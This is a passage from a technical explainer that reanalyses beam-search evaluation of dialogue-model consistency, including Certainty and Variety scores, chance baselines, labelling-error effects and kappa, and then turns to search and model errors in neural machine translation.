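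A quicker test would skip the generated lists and check whether the model rates a consistent reply as more probable than a contradictory one, both written in advance. Sato's thesis tried this on ten dialogue models. For each model, it used five conversations where the model rated the consistent reply higher and five where it rated the contradictory one higher. The models' own lists of ten replies contained contradictions at nearly the same rate in both groups. The sample was only 100 lists, but the result doesn't support the shortcut.

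### Results with a beam of 10

The table below shows the scores with B = 10 and lists of ten. Each cell gives the score for confirmation questions first and refutation questions second. The overall share is the product of the two published scores.

| Model | Certainty | Variety | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender 400M | 0.806 / 0.747 | 0.780 / 0.775 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Blender 1B | 0.832 / 0.752 | 0.832 / 0.753 | 0.69 / 0.57 |
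| Blender 3B | 0.856 / 0.768 | 0.824 / 0.737 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| DialoGPT 345M | 0.938 / 0.917 | 0.750 / 0.669 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| DialoGPT 762M | 0.883 / 0.918 | 0.671 / 0.713 | 0.59 / 0.65 |

Refutation questions have only two answers, yet even the best model on them, DialoGPT 762M, gave contradictory replies all ten times for about 8 percent of the questions. The Blender models did so for 23 to 25 percent.

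Sato and colleagues point out that DialoGPT has higher Certainty and Blender has higher Variety. Each of Blender's lists is more likely to contain mostly acceptable or mostly unacceptable replies. Variety leaves out lists with no acceptable replies, so Blender scores higher on it for refutation questions even though a smaller share of its replies is acceptable overall (57 or 58 percent, against 61 and 65 percent for DialoGPT).

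Larger Blender models did better on confirmation questions. On refutation questions, Certainty rose from 0.747 for the smallest model to 0.768 for the largest, but the overall share didn't improve. The rise in Certainty is about 1.3 standard errors for samples of this size, so it could be chance.

### Results with wider beams

Sato and colleagues repeated the test with beams up to 50. With B = 40, DialoGPT 345M reached a Certainty of 1.0 on both types of question, while its Variety on refutation questions dropped from 0.669 to 0.58. They call this a trade-off between the two scores.

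Most of that drop is harmless, as in the Leeds example. At B = 10 the overall share of acceptable replies for these questions was 0.917 × 0.669 = 0.613. If that share had stayed the same while Certainty rose to 1.0, Variety would have fallen to 0.613 because its average would include the lists that previously held no acceptable replies. This accounts for roughly 60 percent of the drop. The rest, from 0.613 to 0.58, is a real but fairly small decline in the share of acceptable replies.

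If the lists grew with the beam, as they presumably did, the average number of acceptable replies per list rose from about 6 out of 10 to about 23 out of 40.

### Beam search against three alternatives

Sato and colleagues also compared beam search with nucleus sampling, diverse beam search and unlikelihood training as ways to get ten replies from Blender 3B. Diverse beam search penalizes parts of the beam for repeating each other. Unlikelihood training trains the model to give contradictory replies a lower probability, and they combined it with an ordinary beam of 10. The weight α sets the strength of this training. With α = 0 the model is trained on the same examples without the penalty, so this row is the control. Each cell again gives the figure for confirmation questions first.

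| Method | Certainty | Variety | Overall share | Inputs scored, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.856 / 0.768 | 0.824 / 0.737 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 1,566 / 1,403 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.999 / 0.981 | 0.758 / 0.478 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 991 / 882 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.755 / 0.462 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 818 / 684 |
| Extra training, α = 0 | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.406 / 0.759 | 0.41 / 0.76 | 1,914 / 1,871 |
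| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | 0.943 / 0.900 | 0.920 / 0.938 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 1,806 / 1,887 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 0.910 / 0.937 | 0.969 / 0.968 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 1,654 / 1,811 |

Diverse beam search and nucleus sampling nearly always put an acceptable reply in the list, but on refutation questions fewer than half of their replies were acceptable. That looks worse than chance, apparently because Blender tends to answer "yes". With nucleus sampling, about 76 percent of its replies to confirmation questions were "yes", the correct answer, but so were about 54 percent of its replies to refutation questions, where the correct answer is "no". After the extra training with α = 0, the model tended to answer "no" instead.

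Averaging the two types of question removes most of this bias. The overall share of acceptable replies is then 0.64 for beam search and 0.61 for both diverse beam search and nucleus sampling. The last two reached almost perfect Certainty while losing very few acceptable replies, which is hard to see from the Variety column alone. Only unlikelihood training clearly raised the share, to 0.86 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 10, although its Certainty stayed below 1.0.

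The training examples for the unlikelihood model came from the same corpus and question templates as the test, though from different sentence pairs. A model could learn to handle this kind of question without becoming more consistent in ordinary conversation, and the study did not test whether consistency improved there.

In the published examples, the confirmation questions are phrased positively ("Are you…?") and the refutation questions negatively ("Aren't you…?"). A negative question like this suggests a "yes", so the lower scores on refutation questions may come partly from the phrasing. Asking each question both ways would separate the effect of phrasing from that of the correct answer. Sato and colleagues did write all four combinations of phrasing and answer for their training examples.

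### The inputs that dropped out

To keep the analysis simple, Sato and colleagues dropped an input if the classifier failed to sort even one of its ten replies into "yes" or "no". The last column of the table shows how many of the 2,000 inputs remained, which ranged from 684 to 1,914 depending on the method and the type of question. Each row therefore describes a different set of questions.

For beam search on refutation questions, 0.768 of the 1,403 remaining lists, or about 1,078, held an acceptable reply. Anywhere from none to all of the lists for the 597 dropped inputs could also have held one, so Certainty over the full 2,000 inputs is between 0.54 and 0.84. The same calculation for nucleus sampling gives a range of 0.34 to almost 1.0. Nucleus sampling probably has the higher Certainty, since a list with one unclear reply can still contain a plain "no", but the published figures don't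 prove it.

The problem is worse when measuring the effect of beam size, because a longer list is more likely to include an unclear reply. With lists of ten, DialoGPT 345M kept 924 of its 2,000 refutation questions (46 percent). If every further ten replies had the same 46 percent chance of all being clear, only about 91 questions would be left with lists of 40. The true number should be higher, because unclear replies cluster in the same lists. In a separate check, about 13 percent of top-ranked replies got no label. If unclear replies were spread independently at that rate, 76 percent of the lists of ten would have dropped out, but across the five models 38 percent did.

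Sato and colleagues give these counts only for lists of ten, so readers can't tell how many questions the Certainty of 1.0 at B = 40 is based on. The remaining questions are probably the ones the model answers most directly, which may not be typical. A better rule would drop only the unclear replies, or count them as unacceptable, and keep the same questions at every beam size.

### Errors in the automatic labels

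To check the classifier, Sato and colleagues labelled 500 top-ranked replies by hand, 100 from each model. The classifier labelled 433 of them and got about 34 wrong, an accuracy of 92.1 percent.

Certainty depends on the single best reply in a list, so an error rate of 8 percent can matter much more than it would for an average. If the classifier wrongly accepted each reply in a list of ten contradictory replies with a probability of 0.079, independently, the list would have a 1 − 0.921¹⁰ = 56 percent chance of counting as a success. With 40 replies the chance would be 96 percent. Errors on near-copies aren't independent, since a classifier that misclassifies one will usually misclassify the others, so the real effect must be smaller. It is still in the same direction as the main result, because longer lists are more often falsely counted as successes, which raises Certainty, and each of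 these lists adds a very low share to the Variety average.

The mistakes described in the study are of this kind too. In one example, the model had said that buying a house was the last thing it wanted to do. Asked whether it hadn't been desperate to buy one, it replied "No, I just wanted to buy a house." The classifier accepted the reply because of the "no". Replies that contradict themselves like this are fairly common. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, examined 50 contradictory replies from each of eight models. They found self-contradicting replies from seven of the models, with between 4 and 12 out of 50 for each, including 6 for Blender 3B. They found none among 200 contradictions written by people.

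Hand-labelling only the lists that succeed because of a single reply would settle most of this, and there can't be very many of them at B = 10.

### Does a lower Variety mean worse replies?

Sato and colleagues write that widening the beam lowers Variety and therefore output quality, but they didn't measure output quality. They argue that a chatbot will also need to discard dull or irrelevant replies, so it needs plenty of consistent ones to choose from. They present this as a hypothesis early in the paper and as a finding in the results section.

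The argument requires a large number of acceptable replies, but Variety measures their share of the list. As the beam of DialoGPT 345M widened, the share fell while the number roughly quadrupled. A reranker has at least as much choice with 23 consistent replies as with 6, unless the new ones are near-copies of the old, which neither score can detect.

The share of acceptable replies does matter if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose a filter correctly judges 75 percent of acceptable replies and 75 percent of unacceptable ones. From a list of ten replies, five of them acceptable, it passes on average 3.75 acceptable replies and 1.25 unacceptable ones, so about three quarters of the replies that pass are acceptable. If only two of the ten are acceptable, it passes on average 1.5 acceptable replies and 2 unacceptable ones, so only about 43 percent of the replies that pass are acceptable.

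Real filters are about that unreliable. The 2024 study by Sato and colleagues tested contradiction detectors on replies from the eight models. Half of the replies were contradictory, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector trained on human-written contradictions scored 0.952 on other human-written contradictions, but between 0.540 and 0.655 on the models' replies. Training on contradictions from other models raised the scores on the models' replies to between 0.690 and 0.800.

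With the 75 percent filter, the fall in Variety for DialoGPT 345M has a roughly neutral effect on reply quality. At B = 10, about 86 percent of the replies that pass the filter are acceptable, but 8.3 percent of the questions have no acceptable reply in the list, so the chatbot gives an acceptable reply about 79 percent of the time. At B = 40, every list has an acceptable reply, and the chatbot gives one 81 percent of the time. These are rough estimates from published averages, and they assume that every list with an acceptable reply has the average share of them. They show no loss of quality at B = 40, but a two-point gain isn't worth four times the computation.

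*Last Layer Logits to Logic* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct measurement with a newer kind of model, a large language model that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). As the beam widened, the share of questions with a correct top answer rose until B = 20. But the lists as a whole became less accurate, as measured by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned.

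Wider beams can also make the final choice worse, depending on the program that makes it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) works through a case where a scorer with random errors rates one correct candidate and n − 1 incorrect ones, and the highest score wins. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the luckiest incorrect candidate gets a boost of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

while the correct one gets none on average. The boost is about 2.1σ for 10 candidates and 2.7σ for 40. If the correct candidate is better than the others by 2.4σ, the wider search is on the wrong side of the line. With more than one correct candidate the danger is smaller, since they can be lucky too, and in Sato and colleagues' lists the acceptable replies multiply along with the contradictory ones.

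### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 study on models from 2024 to 2026. Sato's January 2024 thesis reprints the results for the same five models. The 2024 collection by Sato and colleagues covers more recent models. It contains 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies, each judged by three people. But it keeps only one reply per model for each question, so it can't be used to compute Certainty and Variety, which need a whole list.

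The collection suggests that the yes/no test would now be too easy. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 replies from a model and kept one that an automatic detector rated most likely to be contradictory. Even so, only 113 of ChatGPT's 3,798 clearly labelled replies, or 3 percent, were contradictory, compared with 58 percent for a 3-billion-parameter version of Blender 2. A model that seldom contradicts itself would have a Certainty near 1.0 even with a narrow beam.

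Both scores still have room to improve on harder tasks. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports similar quantities for lists of 16 sampled solutions. On a difficult set of 441 problems, the overall share of correct solutions averaged 24.17 percent. Among 186 problems that greedy decoding got wrong, the 16 samples included the right answer 79.03 percent of the time. On the difficult set, a method called WSC for selecting an answer from the samples closed only 12.54 percent of the gap between a simple majority vote and a perfect choice.

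## Comparing the scores with chance

Sato and colleagues take 0.5 as the chance rate for Variety because each question has only two possible answers. They concluded that the models lean towards consistent replies because all five scored above 0.5 with a beam of 10. That is probably true, but the scores don't establish it, because a model that answered at random could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on how long its lists are and how often the replies in a list agree. Sato and colleagues give no chance rate for Certainty. The baselines below follow from the study's definitions and published scores but are not part of the study.

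### What coin flips would score

Suppose each reply is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others. A list of n replies then holds no acceptable reply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Certainty times Variety always equals the overall share of acceptable replies, which here is p, so

$$\text{Certainty} = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad \text{Variety} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

For a fair coin, p is 0.5:

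| List length n | Certainty | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5005 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The row for n = 2 is easy to check by hand. Both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither may be acceptable, and these four cases are equally likely. Variety excludes the last case and averages the shares from the other three, which are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, to give 0.667.

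A coin-flipper's Variety falls as its lists get longer, even with the same coin. The 0.5 baseline is accurate for lists of ten but too low for short ones. A Variety of 0.6 would be above chance for a list of ten but below chance for a list of two.

The baseline for Certainty is much harder to beat. Ten coin flips have a 0.999 chance of including at least one success, while the five models scored between 0.747 and 0.938 with lists of ten. The models fall short, even though more than half of their replies are acceptable, because the replies in a list tend to be right or wrong together.

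In the extreme case, a single coin flip decides the whole list, so either all n replies are acceptable or none are. Certainty is then 0.5 and Variety is 1.0 at any list length. For an intermediate case, suppose each question has its own acceptance rate, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A list of ten replies then has a Certainty of 10/11, or 0.909, and a Variety of 0.55.

All these coin-flippers have an overall share of 0.5, so the overall share is the score to compare with 0.5. On refutation questions, where the correct answer is "no", Blender 3B has an overall share of 0.566. Its Variety of 0.737 is much further above 0.5, but a coin-flipper whose replies agreed often enough to lower its Certainty to 0.68 would have the same Variety.

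### How much of the fall in Variety is real

When the beam of DialoGPT 345M widened from 10 to 40, its Variety on refutation questions fell by 0.089, from 0.669 to 0.58. The rise in Certainty alone accounts for about 0.056 of the drop, and the remaining 0.034 or so is a real loss of acceptable replies. These figures come from raising Certainty first and then lowering the overall share from 0.613 to 0.58. Reversing the order changes them little, giving 0.053 for Certainty and 0.037 for the real loss.

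The model's lead over chance shrank by more than half when measured by Variety, from 0.169 to 0.08, and by about 30 percent when measured by the overall share, from 0.113 to 0.08. The replies moved towards the chance rate, but less than the published scores suggest.

### The effective number of candidates

Ten replies that are always right or wrong together give a filter only one chance to find a good one. The effective number of candidates, m, measures how many chances a list really offers. It is the number of independent replies, each acceptable with a probability equal to the overall share, that would produce the observed Certainty. Setting 1 − (1 − share)ᵐ equal to Certainty and solving for m gives

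$$m = \frac{\ln(1-\text{Certainty})}{\ln(1-\text{overall share})}$$

These are the results for Blender 3B on refutation questions, with lists of ten:

| Method | Overall share | Observed Certainty | Certainty of ten independent replies | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.566 | 0.768 | 0.9998 | 1.75 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.469 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 6.3 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.459 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 8.3 |
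| Unlikelihood training, α = 10 | 0.907 | 0.937 | 1.000 | 1.2 |

Ten replies from beam search give a filter about as many chances to find an acceptable reply as 1.75 independent replies would. About 325 of the 1,403 lists had no acceptable reply. If the replies had been independent and the same overall share had been acceptable, fewer than one list would have had none. Diverse beam search, which penalizes repetition, raises the equivalent number of independent replies to 6.3, and nucleus sampling, which draws the ten replies separately, raises it to 8.3.

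The unlikelihood-trained model has the lowest effective number and the best replies. A single reply from it is acceptable about 91 percent of the time, and a list of ten contains at least one acceptable reply only 94 percent of the time, because the replies in a list are nearly always all acceptable or all unacceptable. The effective number therefore shows how much a filter could gain from having more candidates, not how good the replies are.

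It also helps explain why DialoGPT had higher Certainty than Blender with ordinary beam search. On refutation questions, lists of ten from the two DialoGPT models are equivalent to 2.4 and 2.6 independent replies, compared with 1.6 to 1.75 for the three Blender models. Ordinary beam search tends to produce lists of near-copies, which usually give the same answer ten times. But the effective number depends only on whether the replies are acceptable, so ten differently worded refusals would lower it as much as ten copies of one refusal.

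### Why the fair comparison is with sampling

Even independent draws usually have an effective number below n, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model draws every reply independently but always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Certainty and the overall share are then both 0.5 at any list length, so the effective number is 1.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 128 competition problems from MATH an average of 27 percent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct solution 96 percent of the time. With the solve rates measured for each problem, the figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. By the formula above, ten independent tries on these problems are equivalent to about 3.0 tries on equally hard ones.

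Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the independent-draw formula, applied to the average success rate, gives an upper limit on Certainty when replies are drawn independently. The chance that n independent draws all fail, (1 − θ)ⁿ, is convex in the success rate θ, so averaging it over easy and hard questions gives a higher failure rate than calculating it once from the average θ.

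They also measured how much of the correlation between samples comes from difficulty, using a public record in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Differences in difficulty produced a correlation of 0.402 between attempts at the same problem. Changes in a problem's success rate between sessions accounted for only 0.0007. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a study of training on sampled answers, reports a similar loss in smaller groups. One of its models passed 42 percent of the time, and in 43 percent of its groups of four answers, all four passed or all four failed. Independent answers at that pass rate would do this 14 percent of the time. Each group of four was worth 2.0 independent answers.

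Beam search is therefore best compared with sampling from the same model on the same questions. For Blender 3B, that means comparing 1.75 with 8.3 rather than 10. The gap between 8.3 and 10 can come from differences between questions, while most of the gap between 1.75 and 8.3 comes from the search. This comparison is rough, since Sato and colleagues dropped different questions for each method and kept 684 for nucleus sampling. The 8.3 also depends on only about four lists with no acceptable reply. With two such lists it would be 9.5, and with eight it would be 7.2.

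Some papers use the same phrase for a different quantity. Bay and Yearick, like many others, use a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys, in which n attempts with correlation ρ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. It describes how precisely the attempts estimate an average, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick stress that this ceiling doesn't apply to the chance of finding at least one correct answer, which keeps rising with n. A list's Certainty can therefore still improve long after Kish's number has levelled off.

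### What a longer list would do by itself

Sato and colleagues presumably lengthened the lists along with the beam, so some of the rise in Certainty would have happened without any change in the search. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose each question has its own acceptance rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Replies to the same question are independent once its rate is fixed. The chance that a list holds no acceptable reply is then

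$$P(\text{none}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

Bay and Yearick use the same distribution and show that the overall share is a/(a + b) and the correlation between two replies to one question is 1/(a + b + 1). For DialoGPT 345M on refutation questions with lists of ten, a = 0.76 and b = 0.48 reproduce the published Certainty of 0.917 and overall share of 0.613, and give a correlation of 0.45.

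With the same a and b, lists of 40 have a Certainty of about 0.97, so longer lists alone would account for roughly two thirds of the rise from 0.917 to 1.0. The estimate treats the eleventh to fortieth replies as no different from the first ten. Replies lower in a ranked list may differ more from the top one, which would raise Certainty further.

### How labelling errors inflate Certainty

An automatic classifier decided which replies were acceptable, and it was wrong on 7.9 percent of the replies that Sato and colleagues checked by hand. Errors in both directions partly cancel in the overall share. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, shows how far. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it is

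$$\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $q_1$ is the chance that the classifier accepts a good reply, and $q_0$ is the chance that it rejects a bad one. If both are 0.921, Blender 3B's share for beam search moves only from 0.566 to 0.578. The unlikelihood-trained model's share moves further, from 0.907 to 0.983, because a model with few bad replies has most of its errors in one direction.

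Certainty isn't protected in this way, because one wrongly accepted reply makes a failed list count as successful. How often this happens depends on how strongly mistakes cluster within lists, as they do when the replies are near-copies.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured such clustering in a different setting. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based programs checked them. Checking errors on two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.530. By Kish's formula, the eight answers were equivalent to only 1.70 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from mixing problems where checking errors are common with problems where they are rare, and Xin doesn't separate that part from the rest.

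The table covers lists made up entirely of bad replies, assuming that the classifier accepts 7.9 percent of such replies. The beta distribution again describes the clustering. The last column gives the true Certainty that would produce Blender 3B's measured value of 0.768.

| Classifier's errors within a list | All-bad lists of 10 that pass | All-bad lists of 40 that pass | True Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
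| Independent | 56% | 96% | 0.47 |
| Correlated at 0.53 | 20% | 27% | 0.71 |
| Always the same for the whole list | 8% | 8% | 0.75 |

The top row can't be right for beam search. Certainty is never lower than the overall share of acceptable replies, because every list with an acceptable reply counts as a success. Blender 3B's corrected share is at least 0.53 even if the classifier never rejected a good reply, so its true Certainty can't be 0.47. The classifier's errors must therefore cluster, unless it accepts fewer than 7.9 percent of bad replies. Sato and colleagues don't report separately how often it accepts bad replies and how often it rejects good ones.

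With nucleus sampling, the replies in a list differ more, so labelling errors are probably closer to independent. These errors are then likely to improve sampling's scores more than beam search's, which would make the gap in Certainty between the two methods look larger than it is.

Lists that succeed because of one reply are the most doubtful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of generating many solutions and keeping those that pass a checker, gives the formula for the share of passing replies that are really bad:

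$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

Here α is the true rate of good replies and ε is the chance that the checker passes a bad one. With ε at 0.079, about 7 percent of accepted replies are bad when half of all replies are good (α = 0.5), and 60 percent are bad when only one in twenty is good (α = 0.05). The study proves that the share of bad replies among those accepted rises with the number of attempts needed before one passes.

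### Sampling error

The published scores also vary by chance, because they come from a limited number of questions. The standard error of a Certainty C measured on N inputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}}$$

For Blender 3B with beam search, C is 0.768 and N is 1,403, which gives a standard error of 0.011 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.75 to 0.79. The effective number of 1.75 has a standard error of less than 0.1, so its difference from the figure for sampling is not due to chance.

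The fall in the overall share for DialoGPT 345M is less certain. Because replies to the same question tend to agree, the share varies widely from list to list, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 under the beta model. With 924 questions at B = 10, the standard error is 0.011. Sato and colleagues don't say how many questions remained at B = 40. If about 900 remained, the fall of 0.034 is roughly twice its standard error. If only 91 remained, as expected if questions dropped out independently, the fall is smaller than its standard error.

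The same uncertainty affects the Certainty score of 1.0. If the true value were 0.97, as the longer lists alone would suggest, a sample of 91 questions would contain no failed lists about 7 percent of the time, while a sample of 900 would almost always contain at least one.

### What kappa would add

Statisticians have a standard way to separate real agreement from luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, describes Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond luck by the largest amount there could be:

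$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The correction matters most when one outcome is common. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time. By chance alone, they are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent.

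Kappa could compare a dialogue model's answers with the correct ones. Half of the questions call for "yes" and half for "no", so a model that ignores the question and says "yes" at any fixed rate is right half the time. That makes $P_e$ 0.5, and kappa is twice the average share of acceptable replies over the two question types, minus 1:

| Blender 3B, lists of ten | Average share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
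| Beam search | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Extra training, α = 0 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Unlikelihood training, α = 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Unlikelihood training, α = 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

All six kappa values are above zero, including those of the two methods whose Variety on refutation questions was below 0.5. Here kappa only rescales the average share, so the ranking stays the same. Kappa would make more difference in a test with an uneven mix of "yes" and "no" questions, where a model could score well by always giving the more common answer.

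Kappa could also measure how much the replies within one list agree. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, can treat each reply as a rater answering the question. For two labels, its chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of one label. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that such a baseline comes from an assumption about how raters would behave without real agreement, not from observation.

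Under the beta model, two replies in a beam search list agree about 85 percent of the time on refutation questions. The chance level is 51 percent, so kappa is about 0.69. For nucleus sampling, agreement is 52 percent against a chance level of 50 percent, and kappa is about 0.03. With only two labels and the same number of replies in every list, this kappa is essentially the correlation ρ in Kish's formula.

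These estimates are rough because they rely on Certainty, which for sampling depends on about four failed lists. A direct calculation would use every list, but it needs the number of acceptable replies in each one, which Sato and colleagues don't publish. Those counts would also show the clustering without any formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) counted how many of nine language models mislabelled each of the same 1,000 sentence pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs and right on 290. If their errors had been independent, the expected numbers would have been less than one and about 29.

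Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost every reply is acceptable, as may be the case with newer models. If 97 percent of replies are acceptable, two independent replies agree 94.2 percent of the time. An observed agreement of 95 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.14, even though the replies disagree just 5 percent of the time, a result known as the kappa paradox. A variant that fixes chance agreement at 0.5 would give 0.90 for the same replies. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the baseline before seeing the results, and reporting the raw agreement and the share of each label next to the corrected score.

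## Checking whether the top output gets worse as the beam widens

Most systems use only the top text in the candidate list, and that text often gets worse as the beam widens. In translation, the decline can start at a beam size of about 5, even though a wider beam usually finds a more probable text.

### Search errors and model errors

A bad text can reach the top of the list in two ways. In a search error, beam search misses the text that the model rates most probable. In a model error, the model gives its highest probability to a bad text, so a better search makes the output worse. To tell them apart, run a narrow and a wide beam on the same inputs and compare the two top texts by both log-probability and quality:

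| Top text from the wider beam | Better than the narrow beam's | Worse than the narrow beam's |
|---|---|---|
| More probable | The narrow beam made a search error | The model has an error that the narrow beam was hiding |
| Less probable | The model has an error that the wider beam missed by luck | The wider beam made a search error |

The last row is uncommon, but a wider beam can sometimes lose a text that a narrower one would have kept.

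*Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) instead compares the probability the model gives its output with the probability it gives a human-written text. If the human text is more probable, the search missed a better-scoring text, but if the output is more probable and worse, the model is at fault. In that study's chatbot model, beam search produced extremely probable but degenerate replies, so a better search algorithm was unlikely to help. This test can miss search errors, because an output may be more probable than the human text and still be far from the most probable one.

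### Translation scores at large beams

In earlier statistical translation systems, a larger beam usually improved the translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this still held for neural systems in eight language pairs. In almost every pair, the BLEU score rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. They found that scores fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

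*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its usual name and reported that it starts at beam sizes of 5 to 10. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows how it happens with an example. Greedy decoding translated a description of a woman's husband as "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory", a former Tory councillor. A large beam also kept a version that stops after "Stadtrat" and chose it because it had a better total score, so the translation lost the man's party.

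### Exact search and empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured both kinds of error with an exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation. The search starts with the log-probability of a translation from ordinary beam search as its threshold. It then explores the tree of possible texts one branch at a time and abandons a branch as soon as its total log-probability falls below the threshold, since every further token lowers the total. Each time the search completes a more probable translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's log-probability. At every step it tries the end-of-text token first, which often raises the threshold early and cuts off more branches.

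They translated 2,169 sentences from English to German with a Transformer, the standard kind of neural network for language:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the test sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. A beam of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on every one of these sentences. It also made search errors on another 5.9 percent of the test set, or about one in eight of the sentences whose most probable translation was not empty. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still made search errors on 53.6 percent of the sentences.

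An empty text can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, which is a log-probability of −6.9. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of −10.2, so the empty text is about 27 times as probable. A translation of 10 such tokens has a log-probability of −5.1, so it is more probable than the empty text. A beam of 10 drops the empty text if ten other first tokens have probabilities above 0.001. Stahlberg and Byrne's results fit this pattern, since the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

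The problem also appeared in other networks. The share of empty translations was 47.7 percent for a recurrent network, 41.2 percent for a convolutional one and 25.8 percent for a larger, highly tuned Transformer. Stahlberg and Byrne tried requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but this didn't solve the problem, as many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source.

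### Length bias and length normalisation

Length bias is the tendency of the most probable texts to be too short. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides a text's log-probability by its length $|y|$. A length reward instead adds a fixed bonus λ for each token:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\log P(y)}{|y|}, \qquad \text{rewarded score} = \log P(y) + \lambda\,|y|$$

Stahlberg and Byrne add 1 to every length to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, the empty text then scores −6.9/1 = −6.9 and the 20-token translation scores −10.2/21 = −0.49, so the translation ranks first. With a length reward, the translation ranks first when λ is above 3.3/20, or about 0.17.

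Exact search is slower with normalised scores, because adding a token can now raise the score. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore kept a separate threshold for each length. They could run this test on only 48.3 percent of the sentences, with these BLEU scores:

| Search | Plain log-probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

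With normalisation, beam size no longer affected the score, but the score was 0.7 points below the best result without it. Other tests on the same sentences suggest that length caused nearly all of the problem. Exact search limited to the length of the beam-10 translation scored 37.0, the same as beam search, and exact search limited to the length of the human translation scored 37.9.

Koehn and Knowles had less success with normalisation. It raised the best score in five of their eight language pairs and moved most of the best beam sizes to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped with wider beams. The stopping rule also matters, because when scores are normalised, a text still being generated can grow longer and outscore a finished one. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* reports that an optimal stopping rule alone improved normalised search by 0.9 BLEU points. Stahlberg and Byrne object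 that such corrections have no basis in probability theory and often work only for the beam size they were tuned on.

Length normalisation also can't fix model errors unrelated to length. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that English-to-French systems sometimes copy the source sentence instead of translating it. The share of copies rose from 2.6 percent with greedy decoding to 2.9, 3.2 and 3.5 percent with beams of 5, 10 and 20. Dividing by length does little to prevent this because a copy is about as long as a translation. They then added copied sentences to the training data of an English-to-German system. When these made up 10 percent of the data, accuracy fell by more than half for every method except greedy decoding.

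### Unlikely tokens early in the text
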